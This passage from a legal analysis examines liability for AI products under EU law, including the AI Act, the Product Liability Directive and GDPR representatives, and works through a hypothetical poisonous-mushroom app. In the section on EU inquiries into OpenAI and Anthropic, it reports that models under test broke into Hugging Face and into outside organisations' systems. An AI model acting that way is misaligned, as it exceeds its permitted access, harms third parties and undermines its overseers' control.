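| Representative for a high-risk system, AI Act | Makers outside the EU | Keep documents for ten years, answer authorities, cooperate with them | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for its own failures |
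| Representative for a general-purpose model, AI Act | Suppliers outside the EU, except for most open-source models | The same kinds of task, mainly for the European Commission | The Act's fines for breaking the model rules are for the supplier |
| Representative, GDPR | Companies outside the EU that serve or monitor people there, with some exceptions | Respond to authorities and individuals, keep records | Fines for its own failures |

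Both kinds of AI Act representative must give up the mandate and tell the authorities if the company breaks its duties under the Act. This warns regulators early, but it also removes their contact in the EU just when they need one.

None of these laws makes the stand-in compensate an injured person for what the maker did. The Product Liability Directive can, because it defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer. The German government's explanatory notes list product safety and market surveillance as examples. An AI Act representative fits this definition, so a firm that agreed to store technical documents could owe damages for an injury it could not have prevented.

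Read literally, the definition also covers a GDPR representative. But the German notes trace the definition to the EU's common framework for product rules, so a court would probably exclude someone whose only job is to handle questions about personal data.

It is unclear whether the General Product Safety Regulation covers an app that comes without a device. The Regulation defines a product as an "item", without mentioning software. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the Regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk, but only for those "related to products". If the Regulation does cover apps, every foreign maker of a consumer app needs a responsible person in the EU. That person would usually be an authorised representative, so a poisoned customer could sue them.

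Germany passed its national rules accompanying the Regulation only in February 2026 (*Gesetz zur Änderung des Produktsicherheitsgesetzes und weiterer produktsicherheitsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). An earlier attempt failed when the parliamentary term ended early, as Hengeler Mueller's *Das neue Produktsicherheitsgesetz* explains.

### Rondon v LexisNexis

An English court has considered how much a representative should have to answer for. Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, objected to his profile in a database that companies use to check for money laundering and terrorist financing. The database belonged to World Compliance, an American company whose GDPR representative was LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK. In August 2020 he sued the representative (Bindmans, *Case comment*, 2021). He wanted the company to erase his data, tell those who had seen the profile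 and pay him compensation.

He relied on recital 80 of the GDPR, which says that a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company it represents breaks the rules. LexisNexis replied that a representative is only a point of contact.

In May 2021 the judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, dismissed the claim, though she found that a representative does considerably more than receive mail, since it keeps records, helps people who want to see their data and cooperates with the regulator. According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, she reasoned that the GDPR gives a representative no power to access the data and correct or erase them, and that lawmakers would have said so in the articles if they had wanted to make it liable in the controller's place. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines also reject that kind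 of liability.

Her reading of the text is convincing, but her practical argument is stronger for some remedies than for others. A representative without access to a database cannot erase anything from it, but can pay compensation and then ask the company it represents for reimbursement. The Product Liability Directive works this way and sets out the representative's liability in an article.

The judge gave Sansó Rondón permission to appeal, but the case settled before the hearing, according to Global Data Review's *LexisNexis article 27 liability case settles*. So no higher court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind courts in the EU.

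Foreign companies may still need a GDPR representative despite the ruling. Bindmans points to LocateFamily.com, a site based in Canada that published people's addresses and phone numbers without their knowledge. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €525,000 for having no representative in the EU, which had made it hard for people to get their details removed.

### Apps without an importer or a warehouse

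The list of liable companies in Article 8 works best for physical goods. Somebody has to bring a toaster into the EU, store it and post it, so the customer can usually find a company in the EU to sue. An app can go straight from a foreign company to a phone in Germany. The directive defines an importer as whoever places a product from a third country on the EU market. A foreign maker that supplies its own app directly to customers fits that definition, so the customer has nobody else to sue as the importer. There is no fulfilment service provider either, because nobody packs or posts a download.

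A representative gives customers somebody to sue in the EU, but only if the maker appoints one. The Product Liability Directive doesn't require makers to do so, and the AI Act requires it of them only for high-risk systems. If the General Product Safety Regulation turns out to cover apps, more makers will have to appoint a representative, but some won't, and their customers will have nobody in the EU to sue. Those makers risk a fine, but a regulator may find it as hard to collect the fine as a customer would to collect damages.

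App stores are the most obvious remaining companies to hold liable. Apple and Google have money and offices in the EU, but stores usually show the developer's name. The rule for platforms doesn't apply if an average consumer would understand that somebody else supplies the app, which may well be the case. A claimant could still argue that the store is a distributor, since it delivers the file and often takes the payment. The store would reply that the directive has a separate, narrower rule for platforms, which would mean little if every platform that delivered a product were also a distributor. The text allows both readings, and so much depends on the answer that somebody will probably test it in court early.

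A representative may not be able to pay either. The directive does not require it to have insurance or a minimum amount of money. A small one that represents hundreds of foreign makers could go bankrupt after one serious accident. Bindmans expected GDPR representatives to ask their clients for indemnities even after the ruling in their favour, and product representatives have more reason to. But an indemnity from a four-person company in Singapore is worth only what that company owns. A careful representative will therefore check its clients, charge more or turn some away. That could improve safety, but it could also keep small makers with good products out of the EU.

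Holding a local company responsible for a foreign maker's product makes sense when the company is directly involved in selling it, as an importer or own-brand seller is, because it can choose its suppliers and stop selling a product it has concerns about. A representative that only keeps documents has much less influence over safety, and the main argument for making it pay is that the victim would otherwise have nobody to seek compensation from.

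### Losses outside the directive

There is also no stand-in for a foreign maker when the directive doesn't cover the harm. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, meaning that someone was careless or broke a duty. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In most cases, the claimant would still have had to prove the fault itself.

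The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore remain under national law. Section 823 of Germany's Civil Code requires people to pay compensation when their carelessness injures someone or damages property. Since 1968, German courts have required manufacturers to disprove fault once a claimant has proved that a defective product caused the harm. But section 823 does not generally cover purely financial losses, and other countries have different rules on which losses are covered.

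Suppose a Canadian program wrongly rates a woman in Munich as a bad credit risk and she loses the chance to buy a flat. She has suffered no injury and lost no property or data, so she has no claim under the Product Liability Directive against the maker or its representative. The withdrawn proposal might have made it easier to prove what caused her loss, but it would not have made a representative liable for the maker's fault.

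### The mushroom app

The customer eats the mushroom in January 2027, but which product liability law applies depends on when the app reached the EU market. If the maker launched it in Germany on 15 December 2026, the new act applies. If the maker launched it in summer 2026, the customer may have to rely on the 1989 act, which doesn't mention software or make representatives liable. She could argue that each downloaded copy reaches the market separately, as each toaster does. She could also rely on recital 40 of the directive, under which an update that substantially changes a product counts as a new supply. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

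If the app launched in December, the customer has a good case that it was defective. People use it to avoid poisonous mushrooms, and a product meant to prevent harm can be defective because it fails to do so. A warning on the start screen would not be enough to make the app safe. The maker would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, because tests have already shown AI tools confusing deadly species with edible ones. Its better defences are that the app's verdict is information rather than a product, and that the customer was careless to eat the mushroom, which could reduce her compensation. Carelessness by the guide on the walk would not reduce what the maker owes her.

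It is harder to find a defendant in the EU:

| Possible defendant | Position under the new rules |
|---|---|
| Maker in Singapore | Liable if the app was defective, but outside the EU |
| Importer or fulfilment service provider | None, apart from the maker itself |
| Maker's representative | Liable if the maker appointed one; the AI Act does not require it |
| US model supplier | Possibly liable, if its model counts as a defective component |
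| Model supplier's representative | Possibly liable beside the supplier |
| German retailer | Liable only if it counts as a distributor and names nobody in time |
| App stores | Uncertain |

Unless the US model supplier already has an establishment in the EU, the AI Act requires it to appoint a representative there for its general-purpose model. The maker of the app does not need one. If a court finds that the model was a defective component, the customer may find it easier to sue the supplier's representative than anyone connected with the maker.

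Whether the retailer could be liable depends on how customers get the app for its walks. If it lends them phones with the app installed, it arguably supplies the app for use and so counts as a distributor. The customer could then ask it in writing to name a liable company in the EU, and if it could not do so within a month, the retailer would owe her compensation itself. If it only recommends the app and customers download it from a store, it probably does not supply the app.

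In the open-weight variant, the maker remains liable for the whole app, including a fault in the downloaded model. However, the US company may have no representative in the EU, because the AI Act requires one for open-source models only if they are among the most powerful.

The customer is best off in the own-brand variant. Because the retailer has put its name on the app, the law treats it as the manufacturer, even if it had no part in developing the app. She can sue the retailer, a German company with German assets, for the full amount, and the retailer then has to seek reimbursement from the maker in Singapore.

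## Should the model supplier answer?

In the main version of the mushroom case, no company in Germany has put its name on the app, and the maker is in Singapore. The argument for holding the American company that trained the model responsible is that a few such companies make choices that carry over into thousands of products. The company is also a tempting target because it is probably richer than the maker and easier to find, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

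A supplier chooses the training data and decides how the model responds when its answer is uncertain. If the model tends to misidentify death cap mushrooms as an edible species, the same error can appear in unrelated products, such as a foraging app in Singapore and a recipe app in Spain. The supplier can correct the error for both apps with one new version of the model, while each app's maker can only work around it.

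Testing also costs less when the supplier does it. A thorough test for dangerous advice costs about the same whether ten companies use the model or ten thousand. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a fault shared by thousands of products, that will usually be the supplier. Makers can't easily shift the cost to suppliers by contract, because a four-person company has to accept a large supplier's standard terms or go without the model.

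*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. A supplier controls the model's training and usually benefits from its use.

### The supplier's duties under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has placed these duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains:

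- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- tell makers what the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it and what kind of data they trained it on;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, if they are based elsewhere.

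The information that suppliers must give makers matters most in a case like the mushroom app. It has to include the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy, so the maker should be able to find out whether the supplier meant anyone to rely on the model when choosing what to eat. But none of these duties requires the model to be accurate, so a supplier can disclose that its model is bad at identifying fungi and still sell it.

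Suppliers of the most powerful models have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual computer calculations). The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Finally, it must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

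These extra duties target dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. One wrong answer about a mushroom isn't that kind of danger, but the supplier might still have to report it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count any malfunction of such a model as a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

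Suppliers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the mushroom app runs on one of these models, the supplier may not yet owe the app's maker any documentation when the accident happens in January 2027.

### The open-source exemption

Suppliers of some open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative, though this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. EU lawmakers reasoned that open-source models help research and that publishing them already provides a good deal of transparency. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

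Many models that people call open don't qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the supplier must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required such permission above 700 million users a month. A supplier also loses the exemption if it charges for access or collects personal data in return, unless it uses the data only for the model's security. The supplier may still forbid particular uses that would seriously endanger the public.

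### Models inside other companies' products

A supplier that sells nothing in Europe may still have its model used there because a customer elsewhere has built it into an app. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address this situation in several steps.

The model must first be general-purpose. The Commission generally assumes this if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. An earlier draft proposed 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The 10²³ threshold is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

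Next, somebody must have placed the model on the EU market. A supplier can do this by offering an API or a download there. The model is also placed on the market when a maker builds it into a mobile app and offers the app in the EU through an app store.

The last step is to identify the model's provider, the company that owes the duties. If the supplier delivers the model to a maker in the EU, the supplier is the provider. If the maker is outside the EU, the supplier becomes the provider once the maker's product reaches the EU. But if the supplier has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the maker that integrates the model becomes its provider instead.

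Suppose a supplier in Texas sells a model to a company in Seoul, which uses it in a tutoring app that later launches in France. The supplier becomes the model's provider on the day of the launch, even if nobody has told it about France. If the supplier's contract clearly barred customers from using the model in products for the EU, the Korean company is the provider instead.

Without such a rule, a model could enter the EU through a customer abroad and nobody would be responsible for the duties attached to it. But a maker that inherits those duties is badly placed to carry them out, because it cannot summarise training data it has never seen or explain how the supplier handled copyright opt-outs. The guidelines reduce the duties of companies that modify a model, but not those of companies that only integrate one. A small maker whose supplier has clearly excluded the EU therefore has good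 reason to find another supplier or stay out of Europe.

A supplier could also challenge the rule in court. The guidelines don't bind suppliers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU, but the Texan supplier delivered its model in Korea. The Commission relies on the law's purpose, which is to hold every model used in the EU to the same requirements. That argument is easier to accept for an API, where the supplier's own servers handle each French pupil's requests, than for a model that the Korean company downloaded once.

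The July 2025 guidelines appear to be current. In April 2026, the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* listed no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 2026 but describes the 2025 threshold.

### Makers that modify a model

A maker that trains a model further can become the provider of the modified version. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the European Commission has proposed treating the maker as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The Commission expects a modification on that scale to change the model significantly.

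The maker of the mushroom app fine-tuned the model with 1% of the compute used to train it originally. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the fine-tuning took 3 × 10²³, and the maker would have to use about 33 times as much to reach the 10²⁵ threshold for becoming a provider. Someone who trained a new model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP could well be the provider of a general-purpose model, but for modifications only the share of the original training compute counts.

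Suppliers often keep their training figures secret, however. A maker that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it has to use a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The same 1% can then lead to a different result:

| Original training (FLOP) | Maker's 1% | A third of the original | Substitute threshold | Is the maker a provider? |
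|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | Only if the substitute applies |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Only if the substitute applies |

A maker can therefore acquire duties just because its supplier keeps the original figure secret, unless the maker can reasonably estimate it. Most small makers won't acquire these duties anyway, because even 1% of a very large model's training costs far more than they could afford.

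When a maker fine-tunes a model through an API, it is also unclear which company has modified the model, because the supplier keeps the weights and the training runs on its servers. The guidelines don't settle this, but they suggest that control over the weights may be important. If the supplier made the modification, the maker's percentage doesn't matter.

A maker that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them, and apply its copyright policy to that data. But if the original model has systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the maker also takes on all the safety duties.

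### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the supplier to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or have it recalled. It can also fine the supplier up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €300 million for a supplier with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €50 million.

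At least in law, a foreign supplier cannot avoid accountability by ignoring the Commission's letters. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin explains in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a supplier can be fined for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

A maker can help with enforcement by complaining about a supplier that never gave it the documentation it needs. The European Commission announced a special channel for these complaints in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office's complaint tool for the public covers only the AI systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. The poisoned customer would have to complain about the mushroom app to a German authority instead.

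The AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers when talks are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It may lack the resources to do otherwise. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030.

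### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by late August 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It asked about safety, security and how they train their models.

The best-known inquiries concern harm models did while their suppliers were testing them, with no maker or deployer involved. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules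 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

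Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover either incident because it exempts research and testing before release. But people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The guidelines partly support the Commission, because they define a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require suppliers of models with systemic risk to assess those risks throughout that life. But guidelines cannot override an exemption in the Act. The Commission would have a much better case if the model was already on sale in the EU at the time.

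### The model as a defective component

For compensation, an injured person has to rely on liability law, to which the Commission's guidelines do not apply.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A component can be software, or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. This definition is broad enough to include both a downloaded model and one that an app reaches through an API.

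The model must be defective and must have made the finished product defective. The maker must also have integrated the model or agreed to its integration. Suppose a model regularly confuses milligrams with grams, and an app that advises patients on doses repeats the error. The app then contains a defective component. If the maker instead gives a sound model an outdated list of doses, the app is defective but the model isn't.

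Many real cases will be less clear. A model that is good at most tasks but poor at identifying fungi may still be as safe as people can expect a general tool to be. The supplier's statements would also affect the outcome. An advertisement that shows someone asking whether a photographed plant is edible would raise expectations, while a plain warning in the documentation for makers would lower them.

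The supplier also has a defence that the maker lacks. It is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the maker's instructions.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to hold a company liable as a chatbot's component supplier is a US lawsuit. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbot models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and AI technology to the app's development.

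Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had not made the app. In American law, a component supplier can be liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and that integration made the product defective. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the component claim against Google to go ahead, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. She also accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

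At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true. No court later tested them, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. So the ruling establishes only that a claim like this can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

It would be of limited use against most model suppliers, because Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A supplier that sells API access to thousands of customers on standard terms takes no part in designing their products, so a claimant would have to prove that the model itself was defective.

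### Uses that the supplier cannot foresee

Suppliers object that a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. People use the same model to write wedding speeches and check contracts, and its supplier knows about only some of these uses. A steel company doesn't pay for every injury caused with a steel knife. If suppliers had to answer for every use, they might forbid anything that looked risky, or refuse to serve small makers whose products they had no time to inspect. People would then lose useful medical and legal apps along with the dangerous ones.

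The comparison with steel has limits, because a knife injury depends mostly on what someone does with the knife, while in the mushroom case the model generated the wrong answer. Suppliers also foresee more than the objection implies. Their usage policies list many things that customers must not do, so they have clearly thought about what customers might try. Anyone who offers a model that accepts photos can expect people to ask what is in them. A supplier with an API could also notice thousands of requests about mushrooms, although close monitoring would raise problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

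The law requires less foresight than the objection assumes. To write the documentation, the supplier needs to know what its model can do, not what each customer will build, and it can learn this by testing. Under the Product Liability Directive, it is liable only if the model was defective, and it has a defence if the maker's design was at fault. One reason the European Commission gives for its one-third test is that the original supplier cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk.

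The objection to holding the supplier accountable is strongest for open-weight models, because the supplier cannot see what people do with their copies or correct a fault in them. It is also strong when a maker deliberately removes safeguards. Making the supplier pay in those cases would make it the insurer of other people's decisions, which is hard to justify if it gave the model away. The objection is fairly weak for a common use of a model that runs on the supplier's own servers.

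### The mushroom app

If the US company's model wasn't already on the EU market, it enters that market when the app appears in the German stores. The company is therefore the model's provider and answers to the AI Office. The maker's 1% doesn't change this unless one of the substitute thresholds applies.

After the poisoning, the AI Office could check whether the supplier had given the maker proper documentation, but it could not fine the supplier just because the model was wrong about a mushroom. If the model had systemic risk and the customer's injuries were serious, the supplier would have to report the incident. But the supplier might never hear about the incident, because the AI Act doesn't require the maker of an app like this to pass on complaints.

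If the supplier's terms clearly exclude the EU, the maker in Singapore is the provider of both the app and the model. The supplier then has no obligations to the AI Office for the model, even though it is the company that knows how the model was made. But this could help the customer, because the maker, as a model provider, would need a representative in the EU. She could sue that representative, provided that the maker knew about the rule and obeyed it.

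To claim against the supplier, she would need to show that the fault came from the model. One way is to give her photo to the original model. If it also names an edible species, that suggests a fault in the model. If it identifies the mushroom correctly, the maker's fine-tuning is a more likely cause. If it makes the same mistake but adds a warning, as the models in Quesma's second test nearly always did, the supplier can blame the app for leaving the warning out. But only the supplier can run the version the app was using, and it may have retired that version by the trial.

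The supplier could also argue that it delivered its model to a company in Singapore and never placed a component on the EU market. The Commission's rule that a model enters the market with the app would not defeat this argument, because the rule applies only to the AI Act. The German government chose wording intended to stop foreign manufacturers from escaping liability in this way, and that wording might defeat the argument. A supplier that also sells API access in Germany could hardly make it.

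In the open-weight variant, the customer's expert can download the original model and test it without anyone's permission, but the customer's legal position is weaker. If the licence qualifies and the model doesn't have systemic risk, the supplier needs neither documentation nor a representative. The Product Liability Directive may also not apply if the supplier released the model outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services is arguably acting commercially, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

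In the own-brand variant, the retailer takes over the maker's role for the app, while the US company normally remains the provider of the model. If the US company has excluded the EU, it is unclear who becomes the model's provider instead. The company in Singapore integrated the model and the German retailer put the app on the market, but the guidelines are written as if one company does both.

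## Should the business that deploys the product answer?

The German retailer is easier to reach than the maker in Singapore or the model supplier in the United States, because it has shops, staff and a bank account in Germany. It also chose to use the app on its walks. Model suppliers and open-source advocates argue that a business like this should bear most of the responsibility, because the risk depends on how someone uses a model.

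OpenAI made this argument to EU officials in 2022, while lawmakers were drafting the AI Act. In a paper that TIME later published, it said that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In 2023 a group that included GitHub and Hugging Face, which both host open-source software, asked lawmakers not to treat people who publish components in public repositories like companies that sell finished products. These organisations had an interest in the outcome, but Teichmann, writing in an academic journal, also holds that deployers control who uses a system, for which tasks and with what human checks. He adds that once a supplier has released a model's weights, the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model.

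A deployer also knows its own setting best. Software that summarises text may be harmless in a travel agency but dangerous in a hospital, where one missing word can change a dose. The hospital knows how ill its patients are and whether a nurse checks each summary before acting on it.

This answer works only if a business deploys the product. When someone downloads an app and uses it alone, no business has decided how she will use it, so under this argument she can hold only the maker and the supplier accountable.

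### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties for deployers on those that use high-risk systems. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, from the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets them out. An employer in Lyon that screens CVs with a Canadian company's software would have to:

- follow the maker's instructions and give competent, trained staff the authority to oversee the system;
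- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the maker and the authorities if it may be dangerous;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell its workers about the system before using it on them, and tell applicants that it helps to decide about them.

The rule on serious incidents matters most when the maker is abroad. A deployer must report a serious incident first to the maker, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the maker, it must do the reporting that the Act normally requires of the maker. The French authorities would therefore still hear about an incident if a Canadian maker ignored the deployer's emails.

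Businesses may not realise how much of this work is theirs. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser to deployers of high-risk systems describes a common belief that compliance is the vendor's job. This account draws on one adviser's experience with clients, not a survey, but a business that has bought finished software could understandably believe it.

### Three ways to become the provider

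A downstream business can also take over the maker's duties, which are much heavier and include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before sale. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this happens.

If a bank puts its own name on a high-risk credit-scoring program that is already on the market, the bank and the original maker can agree in a contract to change how their duties are divided.

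A recruitment agency makes a substantial modification if it retrains high-risk hiring software to also score video interviews, which the maker never planned for or assessed. The software is still high-risk, and the agency is now its provider.

If an employer sets up a general chatbot, which is not high-risk, to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the system high-risk and the employer its provider.

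In each case the original maker stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the wording lawmakers adopted in July 2026, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This partly addresses the complaint that downstream businesses lack the information they need to carry out their duties.

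However, the original maker owes no help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The employer that turned the chatbot into a ranking tool would then have all of a provider's duties and no right to assistance. That seems fair if the employer ignored a plain prohibition, but it gives every maker of a general chatbot a reason to include such a prohibition. The exception does not fit the bank or the recruitment agency, because their systems were already high-risk.

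Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including models, must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a company that publishes weights for anyone to download can make a written agreement with thousands of product makers it doesn't know, unless its licence counts as one.

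Smaller changes to a model can leave nobody clearly responsible. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that when a business fine-tunes a model too lightly to become its provider under the one-third-of-compute test, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure the modified model complies. The supplier's documentation may also no longer describe accurately how the model behaves.

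### What the AI Omnibus postponed

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them just before most were due to start, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
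| Systems in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers Articles 25 and 26 as well as the makers' duties, and for many systems it will last well beyond the new date. If a maker has lawfully put a type of system on the market before that date, the high-risk rules apply to that system only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers everyone who handles the system, including deployers. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26, because the maker sold the first copy in November 2027 and has not changed the design since. Systems for private employers and banks have no final deadline, while those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

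Deployers already have a few other duties. They must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems, although the Omnibus clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also forbidden them to use AI to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent. Deployers break this ban only if they deliberately use AI for that purpose, while a maker can break the law by leaving out reasonable safeguards.

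### Models trained on unlawful data

A business may also have to answer for what its supplier did before the two had any dealings. The European Data Protection Board addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. The Opinion distinguishes three situations in which a company has broken the GDPR by training a model on personal data without a legal basis.

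If the company that committed the original breach later uses the model, and the model still contains personal data, authorities have to judge case by case whether the breach makes that use unlawful too.

A different company that uses such a model must make an appropriate assessment of whether the supplier developed it lawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the assessment must be.

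If the supplier made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the original breach doesn't affect later use. The GDPR then applies only to new personal data, such as the photos that users upload. But the Board's test for anonymity is strict. There must be only an insignificant chance that someone could extract training data about a person from the model, or obtain it through ordinary questions, by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

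The Opinion asks a downstream business to investigate whether its supplier obeyed the law, but not to guarantee it. This limit is sensible because a dentist who buys an appointment chatbot can check whether a regulator has ruled against the model's supplier, and can read the training summary that the AI Act requires, but cannot audit billions of web pages. Even a careful business could lose the product, because the Opinion allows an authority to order the supplier to delete an unlawfully trained model if milder measures would not work.

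### Businesses held to their chatbots' words

Courts have rarely accepted a business's argument that its software was to blame. The best-known case began when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after his trip. According to another page on the same site, he could not, and the airline refused to pay.

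Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. According to Pinsent Masons, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and negligently misled him, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on what it told him. In February 2024 the tribunal found for him on every point. It held that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded him about C$650 plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today.

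A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved no dispute between the airline and whoever supplied the software. The Canadian lawyer Sookman, writing in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees the decision as a small step from earlier ones about pre-programmed tools.

A German ruling from May 2026 deals more directly with an outside developer. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify's chatbot had told a visitor that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed the specialist training, and the chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist.

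Aesthetify said that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot, using only texts from Aesthetify that contained no such claim. It also said that the chatbot worked autonomously, so nobody could tell what had caused the answers. The court held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct because it ran the chatbot and had decisive influence over how it communicated with customers. The judges saw proof of that influence in the company's response to the complaint. It quickly stopped the false answers by giving the chatbot a new instruction and adding a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

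The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. It awarded no damages for harm because nobody had claimed any. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

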